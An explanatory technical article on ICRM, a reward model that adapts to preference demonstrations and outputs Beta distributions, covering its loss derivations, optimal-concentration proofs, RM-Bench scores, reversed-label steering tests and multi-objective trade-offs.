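A Beta distribution with parameters α and β has mean μ = α/(α + β) and concentration τ = α + β. For a given mean, a larger τ makes the distribution narrower, because the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

| Distribution | Mean μ | Concentration τ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.7 | 100 | 0.05 |

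Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, in which every value of z is equally likely.

Statisticians like the Beta distribution because it makes Bayesian updating easy. If z, the probability that A beats B, has the prior Beta(α₀, β₀), and A then wins six comparisons and loses two, the posterior is exactly Beta(α₀ + 6, β₀ + 2). With a uniform prior, this is Beta(7, 3). The parameters behave like counts of wins and losses, and τ like the amount of data. A prior that keeps its form under updating is called conjugate.

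In ICRM, z is the probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one, given the prompt and the demonstrations. (VPL also has a variable called z, but there it is a list of numbers describing a user.)

### Two output heads

ICRM's head turns the final hidden state into two numbers instead of one, a utility u and a confidence s. Both depend on the demonstrations as well as on the prompt and the answer. A pair of answers therefore yields four numbers, which ICRM combines as follows, with w marking the chosen answer and l the rejected one:

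μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

τ = Softplus(s_w) + Softplus(s_l) + 1

The function Softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)) turns any number into a positive one. The parameters of the Beta distribution are then α = μτ and β = (1 − μ)τ.

For example, utilities of 1.5 and 0.5 give a mean of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Confidences of 2 and 1 give a concentration of 2.13 + 1.31 + 1 = 4.44, so the output is about Beta(3.25, 1.19), with a standard deviation of 0.19. Raising both confidences to 20 would leave the mean at 0.73 and cut the standard deviation to about 0.07.

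The mean is the Bradley–Terry probability:

E[z] = α/(α + β) = μτ/τ = μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

The utility u replaces the usual score r. The answer with the higher utility wins the comparison regardless of confidence, so ICRM's pairwise accuracy depends only on u. The confidence head can affect accuracy only through its influence on training.

Building τ from one term per answer also limits what it can express. Suppose the demonstrations show that a user likes short answers, and that A and C are short while B and D are long. The demonstrations settle A against B and C against D, but they say little about A against C or B against D. A good measure of evidence would be high for the first two comparisons and low for the others. ICRM cannot produce that pattern, because the formula makes the two totals equal:

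τ(A, B) + τ(C, D) = τ(A, C) + τ(B, D)

### The reconstruction term

Hong and colleagues adapted their loss from *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020), which introduced it for classifiers such as image-recognition networks. The loss treats the label on a preference pair as one observation and trains the network to output the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after that observation.

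Write p(z) for the prior and q(z) for the network's Beta distribution. If the true probability is z, the chosen answer wins with probability z. The logarithm of the label's overall probability then splits into two parts:

log P(label) = {E_q[log z] − KL(q ‖ p)} + KL(q ‖ posterior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are identical. The left side does not depend on q. Increasing the part in braces, which is the evidence lower bound, must therefore bring q closer to the true posterior. ICRM's loss is the negative of this bound, with a weight on the KL term:

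L = −E_q[log z] + λ(N) · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the reconstruction error. To calculate it, start from the integral that defines the Beta function B:

∫ z^(α−1) (1 − z)^(β−1) dz = B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β)

Differentiating the left side with respect to α puts a factor of log z inside the integral. Dividing both sides by B(α, β) then gives

E_q[log z] = ψ(α) − ψ(α + β) = ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)

where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of log Γ. For large x, ψ(x) is close to log x, so at high concentration the reconstruction error ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ) approaches −log μ, the Bradley–Terry loss. At lower concentrations it is larger, by roughly (1 − μ)/(2μτ). In the example with μ = 0.73 and τ = 4.44, it is 0.36, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31.

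A higher mean μ and a higher concentration τ both reduce this error. If training minimized only this error, it would push μ toward 1 and τ toward infinity, until all the probability was at z = 1.

### The KL penalty

The second term of the loss prevents this. With a uniform prior it is

KL = −log B(α, β) + (α − 1)[ψ(α) − ψ(τ)] + (β − 1)[ψ(β) − ψ(τ)]

The penalty is zero for the uniform distribution, 0.60 for Beta(7, 3) and 1.67 for Beta(70, 30), and it grows without limit as the distribution narrows to a point. Since the uniform density is 1 everywhere, the penalty equals the negative entropy of q.

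Other models with Beta outputs need a similar device. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses Beta distributions to represent uncertainty about why people click on search results. In evidential deep learning, one network outputs a distribution over its own prediction, and the paper cites proofs that the losses used for this are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a point. To counter this, it combines an entropy bonus with early stopping, and it treats the remaining spread as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty.

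The penalty also affects pairs that the model already predicts well. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing their scores apart, but Hong and colleagues prove that ICRM's loss pulls the utilities back together when μ is close enough to 1. For a fixed τ and a uniform prior, its gradient with respect to the utility difference is approximately λ(N)/(τ(1 − μ)), which grows as μ approaches 1. They connect this pull to over-optimization, but that claim needs evidence from reinforcement learning.

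The weight on the penalty is λ(N) = λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations and λ is a constant the developer chooses. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 for one demonstration and 0.00625 for sixteen. This is meant to keep the distribution wide when there are few demonstrations and let it narrow as more are added.

### What is Bayesian about it

Several steps require no approximation. If the prior is a Beta distribution and the label follows z, the posterior is also a Beta distribution, and both terms of the loss have closed forms. The split of log P(label) into two parts is an identity.

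In principle, the belief about z before seeing the label should depend on the demonstrations. If they show a user choosing short answers, the prior should favour a short answer. Nobody has a formula for this context-dependent prior, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with the uniform Beta(1, 1), whatever the demonstrations contain. They suggest that simulated users or votes among several preference models could supply a more informative prior.

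The demonstrations are text in the network's input, and the network learns by gradient descent how to use them, as it would with any other loss. The formal model does not use Bayes' rule to update on them, because its only observation is the label on the target pair. A single network also has to produce the distribution for every possible pair and context (amortized inference), with no guarantee that each one is right.

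The weight is another departure from the identity, which holds when λ(N) = 1. At that weight, one label and a uniform prior give Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. A smaller weight makes the same label count for more than one observation.

Joo and colleagues used such a weight because most training inputs occur only once, which gives a uniform prior too much influence next to a single label. A weaker prior would fix that, but it leads to small values of α and β, where the gradients become very large (the derivative of ψ exceeds 10,000 at 0.01). They therefore kept the uniform prior and shrank the KL term. This gives the same mean as the weaker prior would, and multiplying α and β by λ after training gives the same concentration too. ICRM's formulas omit this multiplication.

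### Training

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on Skywork-Preferences-v0.2, which combines the preference datasets MagPie, WildGuard, OffsetBias and HelpSteer 2. They assume that the preferences within each dataset follow a consistent standard, such as the same threshold for safety throughout WildGuard. Each training example came with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations sampled from the training data.

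The backbones were two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose versions trained only to continue text, because assistant training might already have given the models preferences of their own. They dropped examples that exceeded the input limit and trained for one pass over the data on four H100 GPUs, with 512 updates of 128 examples each, or about 65,000 examples. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose 0.1 for the benchmark tests, partly because it gave the widest range of τ as the number of demonstrations changed.

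The ICRM paper describes swapping the chosen and rejected answers only in evaluation, not in training. In the two-type experiments on NP-BTL, the same pair could carry either label, which forced the model to use the context set. In the Skywork mixture, each pair has only one label, so a model could reduce its loss considerably by learning one fixed standard, or by recognising from the topic which dataset an example came from. ICRM still follows reversed labels at test time, perhaps because its backbones had already learned to continue patterns in text.

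### The best possible output

Hong and colleagues ask which distribution gives the lowest loss for a single pair with a known label, treating μ and τ as numbers that training can set freely. They prove that the best μ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the best τ is finite.

The proof combines the two terms of the loss into one. Write k for 1/λ(N), which is N/λ. Then

L = −E_q[log z] + (1/k) · E_q[log(q(z)/p(z))]

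L = (1/k) · E_q[log(q(z) / (p(z) · z^k))]

With a uniform prior, p(z) = 1, so the denominator is z^k. This is almost the density of Beta(k + 1, 1), which is (k + 1)z^k. Supplying the missing constant gives

L = (1/k) · KL(q ‖ Beta(k + 1, 1)) + (1/k) · log(k + 1)

The last term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The unique minimum is therefore α = k + 1 and β = 1, or

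τ* = 2 + N/λ

μ* = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ)

The same argument works for any Beta prior and gives α = α₀ + N/λ and β = β₀. With a uniform prior and λ = 0.1, the optimal values are as follows:

| Demonstrations N | KL weight λ/N | τ* | μ* | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 22 | 0.955 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 42 | 0.976 | 3.71 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 82 | 0.988 | 4.39 |
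| 16 | 0.00625 | 162 | 0.994 | 5.08 |

The last column is the difference u_w − u_l that produces μ*. The ICRM loss, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, gives this difference a finite target. Each doubling of N raises that target by a little less than 0.7.

The effect on the mean resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a classifier toward slightly less than full certainty. With one demonstration, the target is 0.917 instead of 1, and adding more demonstrations reduces the smoothing.

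### Confidence that follows the number of examples

The theorem describes the target for each pair separately. A real network uses the same weights for every pair and its training stops after 512 updates, so it may never reach these values. ICRM's formula for τ does allow them, since it permits any concentration above 1.

A more troubling problem is that the optimal concentration, τ* = 2 + N/λ, depends only on the number of demonstrations, N, and a constant, λ, set before training. With λ = 0.1, τ* is 82 for eight demonstrations that all point to the same standard, eight with random labels, or eight copies of a single example. Each demonstration adds ten to τ*, as though ten more people had judged the target pair, even if the demonstration has nothing to do with that pair.

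In a Bayesian calculation, how much a demonstration narrows the belief about z would depend on what the demonstration contains. For example, a user's choice between two recipes might be strong evidence about how long an answer on tides should be but no evidence about how technical it should be. In ICRM's training target, the schedule λ/N determines how much the belief narrows.

Hong and colleagues examined how τ varied with N on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and found that smaller values of λ gave higher confidence, in line with their theory. But a network that had only learned to count its demonstrations would show the same trend. A better test would keep N at eight, replace informative labels with random ones and check whether τ falls.

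The rescaling that Joo and colleagues describe shows how much of the concentration comes from the weight. With eight demonstrations, ICRM's optimum is Beta(81, 1). Multiplying both parameters by λ/N = 0.0125 gives Beta(1.0125, 0.0125), the exact posterior for a very weak prior and one label. The mean stays at 0.988, but the concentration falls from 82 to 1.025.

### Pairs with divided labels

The theorem assumes that the label is known, but the network has to output its distribution without seeing the label. Two training cases may give the network similar inputs but have opposite labels, either because the annotators differ or because the demonstrations don't reveal enough about them. The following extension to such cases uses the same algebra as Hong and colleagues' theorem but is not part of it.

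Let z be the probability that A beats B, and suppose that a share p of the labels favours A. When B wins, the reconstruction error contains log(1 − z) instead of log z, and the KL penalty is unchanged. The average loss is

L = −p · E_q[log z] − (1 − p) · E_q[log(1 − z)] + (λ/N) · KL(q ‖ uniform)

Combining the terms as before gives a target density proportional to

z^(pN/λ) · (1 − z)^((1−p)N/λ)

This belongs to a Beta distribution with α = 1 + pN/λ and β = 1 + (1 − p)N/λ. The optimum is therefore

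τ* = 2 + N/λ

μ* = (1 + pN/λ)/(2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1 and eight demonstrations, this works out as follows:

| Share of labels favouring A | Best distribution | μ* | τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Beta(81, 1) | 0.988 | 82 |
| 80% | Beta(65, 17) | 0.793 | 82 |
| 60% | Beta(49, 33) | 0.598 | 82 |
| 50% | Beta(41, 41) | 0.5 | 82 |

The mean follows the share of labels, as it should, with a slight pull toward 0.5 that weakens as N grows. However, the concentration does not change with disagreement.

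Suppose that half of users firmly prefer a short answer about tides and the other half firmly prefer a long one, and that the demonstrations give no hint of which kind of user is present. For any particular user, z is close to 0 or close to 1. An honest summary would put most of the probability at the two ends and very little in the middle, as Beta(0.05, 0.05) does. The loss instead favours Beta(41, 41), which puts nearly all the probability between 0.3 and 0.7. That would be a good description of users who are all close to indifferent. ICRM's confidence output cannot tell these populations apart any better than a pooled score can, because the average loss depends on the labels only through p. (ICRM couldn't output Beta(0.05, 0.05) in any case, since its τ is always above 1.)

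If the demonstrations do reveal the kind of user, the network can separate the two groups. The share p then becomes 0 or 1 within each group, and the mean μ moves from 0.5 to 0.012 or 0.988, while τ stays at 82.

By the same calculation, the KL penalty should not cause the collapse that made VPL ignore its context set. The lowest average loss for a given p is −(λ/N) · log B(α, β), evaluated at the best α and β. With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, this is 0.79 if the network ignores the demonstration and p is 0.5, and 0.24 if the demonstration identifies the user's type. VPL's penalty applied to the vector that carried information about the user, so using that information increased the penalty. ICRM's penalty applies only to the final prediction, and using the demonstrations can only lower the best achievable loss. Hong and colleagues' ablation supports keeping the penalty, which improved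 steering between conflicting objectives, while the Beta output without it gave no consistent benefit.

### Is the confidence output useful?

The extension to divided labels is a two-class case of a known result. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide class of evidential methods trains the network toward a fixed target distribution. For classification, the target's parameters are α₀ + η/λ, where α₀ is the prior and η is the true share of each label. The paper analyses the loss that Joo and colleagues proposed, and ICRM's loss differs only in using λ/N as the weight.

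Shen and colleagues trained such networks on image datasets of different sizes. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge should shrink as the training set grows. Accuracy rose with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant, as expected with a fixed target. They also found that the methods' estimate of label noise depended on λ, although label noise is a property of the data.

Evidential networks nonetheless did well at spotting images unlike those in their training set. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them to a type of anomaly detector that learns to give high values to familiar inputs and low values to unfamiliar ones. ICRM's τ might work similarly and fall when a prompt or a set of demonstrations is unusual. That would be useful to a developer, but τ would then measure familiarity rather than how well the demonstrations determine a preference. The image experiments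 involved no demonstrations, so they don't show how τ behaves when demonstrations are unusual.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sets a stricter standard. Such a model should give upper and lower bounds on the probability that one answer is preferred, and those bounds should be calibrated against the true probabilities. ICRM's Beta distribution supplies a range. At the optimum for eight demonstrations and unanimous labels, its central 95% runs from about 0.956 to just under 1. To test such ranges, researchers could collect many labels for each pair from people who apply the same standard as the demonstrations, and count how often the share preferring one answer falls within the predicted range. Hong and colleagues measure calibration by comparing the mix of labels in the demonstrations with ICRM's choices, which depend on u and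 not on s.

One better-founded way to estimate uncertainty comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained several networks on different random subsets of the data and then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The networks tended to agree where the training data determined the answer, and the resulting uncertainty shrank as the data grew. Doing the same for ICRM would require several adaptable reward models instead of one, but only during training.

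## Steering toward a single preference

ICRM's confidence output may be uninformative, but its utility score alone decides which answer wins a comparison. Hong and colleagues tested whether that score follows the demonstrations. More demonstrations improved ICRM's accuracy on a standard benchmark, but only to about the level of models that use none. When the researchers reversed the labels in the demonstrations, ICRM largely reversed its choices too, which is much better evidence that it adapts than the benchmark improvement.

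### RM-Bench

Earlier reward-model benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes this harder because, for most prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains a subtle error.

In one example, the correct answer describes the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. One wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and another makes the same mistake but adds a few words about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the longer wrong answer scored highest.

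RM-Bench has four domains:

| Domain | Prompts | Problem with the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Contains a factual error |
| Safety | 441 | Helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one |
| Math | 529 | Reaches the wrong result |
| Code | 228 | Fails its tests |

Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is hard when the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and the best was right 70.1% of the time overall but only 46.6% on hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

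The overall score is the average of the four domain accuracies, so the 129 chat prompts count as much as the 529 math prompts. This score is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' RM-Bench scores and the performance of the language models trained with them, but the evidence for this correlation was weak (p = 0.07).

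### ICRM's scores

For each domain, Hong and colleagues drew between 1 and 64 demonstrations at random from the domain's own pairs and tested ICRM on other pairs from the same domain. They repeated this four times. The table shows the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs for the overall average. (These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The version from February 2026 has different headline figures.)

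| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 demonstration | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 ± 3.5 |
| ICRM, 2 | 58.0 | 91.3 | 50.8 | 59.3 | 64.9 ± 2.0 |
| ICRM, 4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 65.7 ± 2.0 |
| ICRM, 8 | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 ± 1.6 |
| ICRM, 16 | 64.5 | 92.4 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |
| ICRM, 32 | 69.8 | 91.1 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 ± 0.9 |
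| ICRM, 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
| Static Bradley–Terry model | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Generative judge (Qwen3-4B) | 69.2 | 90.9 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 |

ICRM's average accuracy rose by 10.3 points between 1 and 64 demonstrations. More than half of that gain came from Chat, where accuracy started below chance and rose by 21.9 points. If every prompt counted equally, the overall gain would be about 7.9 points.

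ICRM's results with one demonstration also varied widely depending on which example was used. The standard deviation across runs was 12.6 points in Chat and 15.4 in Safety, but with 64 demonstrations it fell to 3.0 and 0.5.

### Comparison with static models

The 10-point gain is measured against ICRM's own score with one demonstration. The static Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without any demonstrations, and ICRM needed 64 to match it. ICRM finished 0.6 points ahead of that model and 0.5 ahead of the generative judge, but both leads are smaller than the standard deviation of ICRM's average. If every prompt counted equally, the judge would be slightly ahead, at about 73.2% to ICRM's 72.8%.

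Matching the Bradley–Terry model is a modest point in ICRM's favor, because that baseline appears to be twice ICRM's size. It seems to be the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Hong and colleagues also use in their reinforcement learning experiments. The demonstrations helped only because ICRM had learned to use them, since the same demonstrations lowered the accuracy of static models.

Other evaluations suggest that 70.2% is a strong result for a static model with this training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 66.9% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that learned from the same Skywork preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 64.7%, though that entry looks odd because the model does worse on easy comparisons than on normal ones. Both scores fall short of 70.2% by several times ICRM's lead, so a different baseline or evaluation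 could easily change which model scores higher.

None of these scores is high by current standards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes static classifiers trained on 26 million filtered preference pairs. One based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 81.6%, and the best, with 8 billion parameters, reached 92.8%. An experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped, reached 96.0%. Generative judges have improved too, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter model. ICRM was trained on only about 65,000 examples and might improve with more data. But a developer who only wants a reward model to recognise correct answers has little reason to supply 64 demonstrations.

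### Beyond the training range

ICRM was trained with at most 16 demonstrations. Its average rose by about 7 points up to eight demonstrations, then levelled off through 16. It rose another 3.4 points when the number of demonstrations went beyond the training range, to 32 and 64.

This result is encouraging because reward models do not always work well on inputs longer than those they trained on. In Math, even the concise version of a demonstration takes about 740 tokens, so 64 of them take about 47,000. ICRM trained on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens, so it must have either handled much longer inputs here or received only part of the demonstrations.

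Using more demonstrations also leaves less data for testing. If each one came from a different prompt, 64 demonstrations would use half of the Chat prompts and leave only 65.

### What the demonstrations could teach

Examples about other subjects can help ICRM spot a factual error only by indicating which kind of difference matters. A demonstration about Schrödinger's cat, for instance, can indicate that an accurate answer should rank above a more polished one, but it contains no information about the French Revolution.

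But demonstrations from the test domain can also reveal how the benchmark's makers produced the answers. In Chat, the detailed rejected answers average 406 tokens and the detailed chosen ones 351, or 489 and 423 with formatting. When both answers have the same detailed style, preferring the shorter one would therefore often work without any knowledge of the facts. Rejected answers are also longer in Safety, but in Math and Code the lengths are almost equal.

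ICRM's gains were largest in Chat and Safety, which is consistent with it having learned to judge responses by length. Four domains are too few to establish that it did, and a length rule could not explain the whole result, because it would fail whenever the correct answer had the more elaborate style. A better experiment would use demonstrations from a different dataset that rewards factual accuracy but has no such difference in length. If Chat accuracy still rose by 20 points, ICRM would probably be using the general standard.

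### Reversed labels

Hong and colleagues ran a more revealing test on two other datasets, SafeRLHF and HHH Alignment. The second contains comparisons of answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the standard condition, the demonstrations and test pairs kept their original labels. In the reversed condition, the researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in both, so the correct prediction was the more harmful or dishonest answer.

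ICRM followed the reversed standard more often as the number of demonstrations grew. In up to 89% of the test pairs, it picked the answer that the original annotators had rejected.

A reward model that ignores the labels in its demonstrations cannot do this, because its choices stay the same after the reversal. Its two accuracies always add up to 100%, so scoring 89% on reversed labels would mean scoring 11% on the original ones. ICRM must therefore have used the labels.

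The gain on RM-Bench is weaker evidence because the demonstrations there agreed with what ICRM had learned in training. They could have helped by indicating the subject, format or typical length of a good answer, or just by making the input look more like ICRM's training data. The reversal changes only the labels and keeps the same subject matter and answers.

This kind of test is older than adaptable reward models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes experiments that flipped the labels of examples in a language model's prompt but kept the original labels for scoring. A model that followed the examples perfectly would therefore score 0%. With every label flipped, GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it. Larger models were better at following flipped labels.

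Small language models still struggle to follow flipped labels. In experiments on movie reviews, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they matched flipped labels only 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two datasets, barely above chance. ICRM is also small, with 4 billion parameters, so its training with demonstrations probably explains most of its advantage. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, had weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored that ability, even though none of those examples had flipped labels.

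A complete reversal is still a simple change of standard. ICRM had already learned about safety from its training data, so the demonstrations only had to show whether the usual standard or its opposite applied. In principle, one reliable demonstration would be enough. ICRM's accuracy kept rising with more demonstrations, which suggests that its original standard was still counteracting them.

A preference for hedging every claim is harder for ICRM to learn. It is neither the usual safety standard nor its opposite, so ICRM would have to work out which feature of the answers matters as well as whether the user wants more or less of it. The reversal test shows that ICRM can reverse the preferences it was trained on, even to favor harmful answers, but it does not measure whether ICRM can also identify the relevant feature. Wang and colleagues use a modified form of the test on personalized reward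 models.

### A graded test on moral dilemmas

Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a share r of demonstrations from SafeRLHF, varying r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on pairs about moral dilemmas.

The dilemmas come from *princi/pal*, a game in which players raise a virtual pet by advising it on moral questions. These range from easy ones, such as whether to pick up trash, to harder ones, such as whether to lie in court for a friend who claims to be falsely accused. Players supplied more than 12,000 pieces of moral reasoning.

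Using different datasets for the demonstrations and the test makes it harder to succeed by copying details of the examples, but it also makes the right answer less clear. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer dangerous questions might still think it wrong to lie in court. The test assumes that reversing a person's safety preferences should also reverse their choices in moral dilemmas.

Hong and colleagues wanted the share of flipped choices to match the share of flipped demonstrations. They wrote p(r) for the rate at which ICRM followed the flipped preference and averaged its distance from r over all 11 values:

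ECE = (1/11) Σ |p(r) − r|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. For example, if 30% of the demonstrations are flipped and ICRM follows the flipped preference on 38% of the test pairs, the distance is |0.38 − 0.30| = 0.08. The researchers also calculated the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares each distance, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large misses count for more.

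ICRM's choices shifted steadily as r increased. Its ECE was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64. A Qwen3-4B generative judge had a higher ECE and RMSE than ICRM at all four context sizes compared (8, 16, 32 and 64). The ICRM figures slightly overstate its performance, because Hong and colleagues used this test to choose among versions with different backbones and values of λ. But every version they compared did better than the judge.

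Some of the improvement from 8 to 64 demonstrations may come from rounding. With eight demonstrations, the closest possible share to 30% is two flipped out of eight, or 25%. If the researchers rounded to the nearest whole number, a model that matched the actual share perfectly would still have an ECE of 0.027 with eight demonstrations, compared with 0.003 with 64. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement, although rounding errors can also partly cancel a model's other errors.

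Hong and colleagues also measured ECE on SafeRLHF with four training losses. All four versions used the same backbone, training data and demonstration format.

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a fixed penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with the penalty λ/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

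Without the KL penalty, extra demonstrations hardly reduced the error. With a fixed penalty, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.14, so ICRM can benefit from more demonstrations without a penalty that shrinks as their number grows. The shrinking penalty gave the lowest error with 32 demonstrations, but the fixed penalty did better with four.

### Should a judge match the share?

A low ECE is only desirable if matching the share of flipped labels is the right goal. Suppose that a user has one consistent standard but labels examples carelessly, so that 30% of the labels are wrong. Out of ten demonstrations, seven support the user's real standard and three support its opposite. If both standards were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the real one are

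(0.7/0.3)⁷ × (0.3/0.7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

This is a probability of about 97%. With 64 demonstrations split 45 to 19, the odds in favor of the majority standard are more than a billion to one, so an ideal judge would apply that standard to nearly every new pair. A judge that matched the split in the demonstrations would apply it to only 70% of new pairs and repeat the user's mistakes at the rate the user made them. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do it in experiments even though they would be right more often if they always chose the likelier option.

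The ECE used here rewards probability matching. The table compares ICRM with some simple strategies.

| Strategy | ECE |
|---|---|
| Always follow the original labels | 0.50 |
| Guess at random | 0.27 |
| Follow the majority of the demonstrations | 0.18 |
| ICRM, 8 demonstrations | 0.099 |
| ICRM, 64 demonstrations | 0.076 |
| Match the share exactly | 0 |

Following the majority gives more than twice the error of ICRM with 64 demonstrations, but it is the better strategy when a user applies a single standard and their labels are noisy.

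Calibration normally concerns predicted probabilities, for which the share of labels favouring an answer can be the right target. If 70% of a user's labels favour the safer answer and the rest are random mistakes, a calibrated model should give the safer answer a 70% chance of being the user's next choice. If it does so on every pair, the safer answer always scores higher, so the model never follows the flipped preference and the test records an error of 0.3.

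For any set of demonstrations, ICRM picks one response from each pair. It could match a 30% share if its choice changes on some pairs when only a few labels are flipped, and on others only when most are. Obvious cases might need more flipped labels than close calls. The low ECE would then depend on the mix of easy and difficult pairs in the test, and the same reward model could have a different ECE on a different mix.

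Flipped labels could also follow a pattern. A user might prefer the franker answer to questions about drugs and the more cautious one to questions about weapons. If 30% of the pairs were about drugs, the ideal judge would depart from the usual standard on those pairs and no others. Hong and colleagues flipped a given fraction of the labels regardless of topic, so their test cannot distinguish a judge that learns such a rule from one that makes the right number of exceptions on the wrong pairs.

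Proportional steering makes more sense when a developer deliberately mixes examples of two goals, such as answering more questions and refusing more of the dangerous ones. A judge that responds in proportion to the mixture gives the developer a range of settings between the two goals, while one that always followed the majority would switch abruptly from one goal to the other as the mixture passed 50%.

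## Steering between conflicting objectives

A chatbot that answers every question will sometimes help people do harm, and one that refuses whenever it is in doubt will often be useless. Developers want different balances between these extremes. The established way to set the balance is to name the objectives in advance and give each a weight. Hong and colleagues tried to set it with a mixture of preference examples instead. The mixture moved ICRM between answering and refusing, but the two objectives hardly conflicted in their main test.

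### Two labels for one pair

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. One answer suggests copying the president's profile photo, and another refuses. They are a conflicting pair because the first is more helpful and the second is less harmful.

Annotators who give a pair of responses a single label must decide how much each objective matters, and they decide this differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) therefore has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so one response in a pair can be labeled more helpful and the other more harmless.

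### The Pareto frontier and hypervolume

Suppose a reward model has several settings, each with a different accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Each setting can be plotted as a point, with one accuracy on each axis. A point dominates another if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates.

For example, among the points (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5), the third is worse than the others on both objectives, so nobody has a reason to use it. The first two form the frontier because switching between them improves one objective and worsens the other.

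Hypervolume summarizes a frontier in one number. With two objectives, it is the area that the frontier dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. From the origin, (0.9, 0.6) dominates a rectangle of area 0.54 and (0.7, 0.9) dominates one of area 0.63. The rectangles overlap in an area of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the hypervolume is

0.54 + 0.63 − 0.42 = 0.75

Perfect accuracy on both objectives would give 1.

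The choice of reference point can change which model looks better. A model with a single setting at (0.85, 0.85) has a hypervolume of 0.72 measured from the origin, slightly less than the two-point frontier's 0.75. But if the reference point is (0.5, 0.5), the accuracy of random guessing, the single-setting model has the larger hypervolume, 0.12 compared with 0.10.

The example also shows that a model can have a high hypervolume without being steerable at all, because hypervolume measures how good the available settings are, not whether users can get the one they want.

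### Objectives with weights

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that rates each answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to produce 19 weights that add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The weights vary with the prompt because safety, for example, matters far more for a prompt about weapons than for a math problem. Most of the ratings also rose with an answer's length, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation.

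ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt and not on the user, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, lets the user choose the weights. It trains a separate reward model for each objective, and these guide a larger language model while it generates text.

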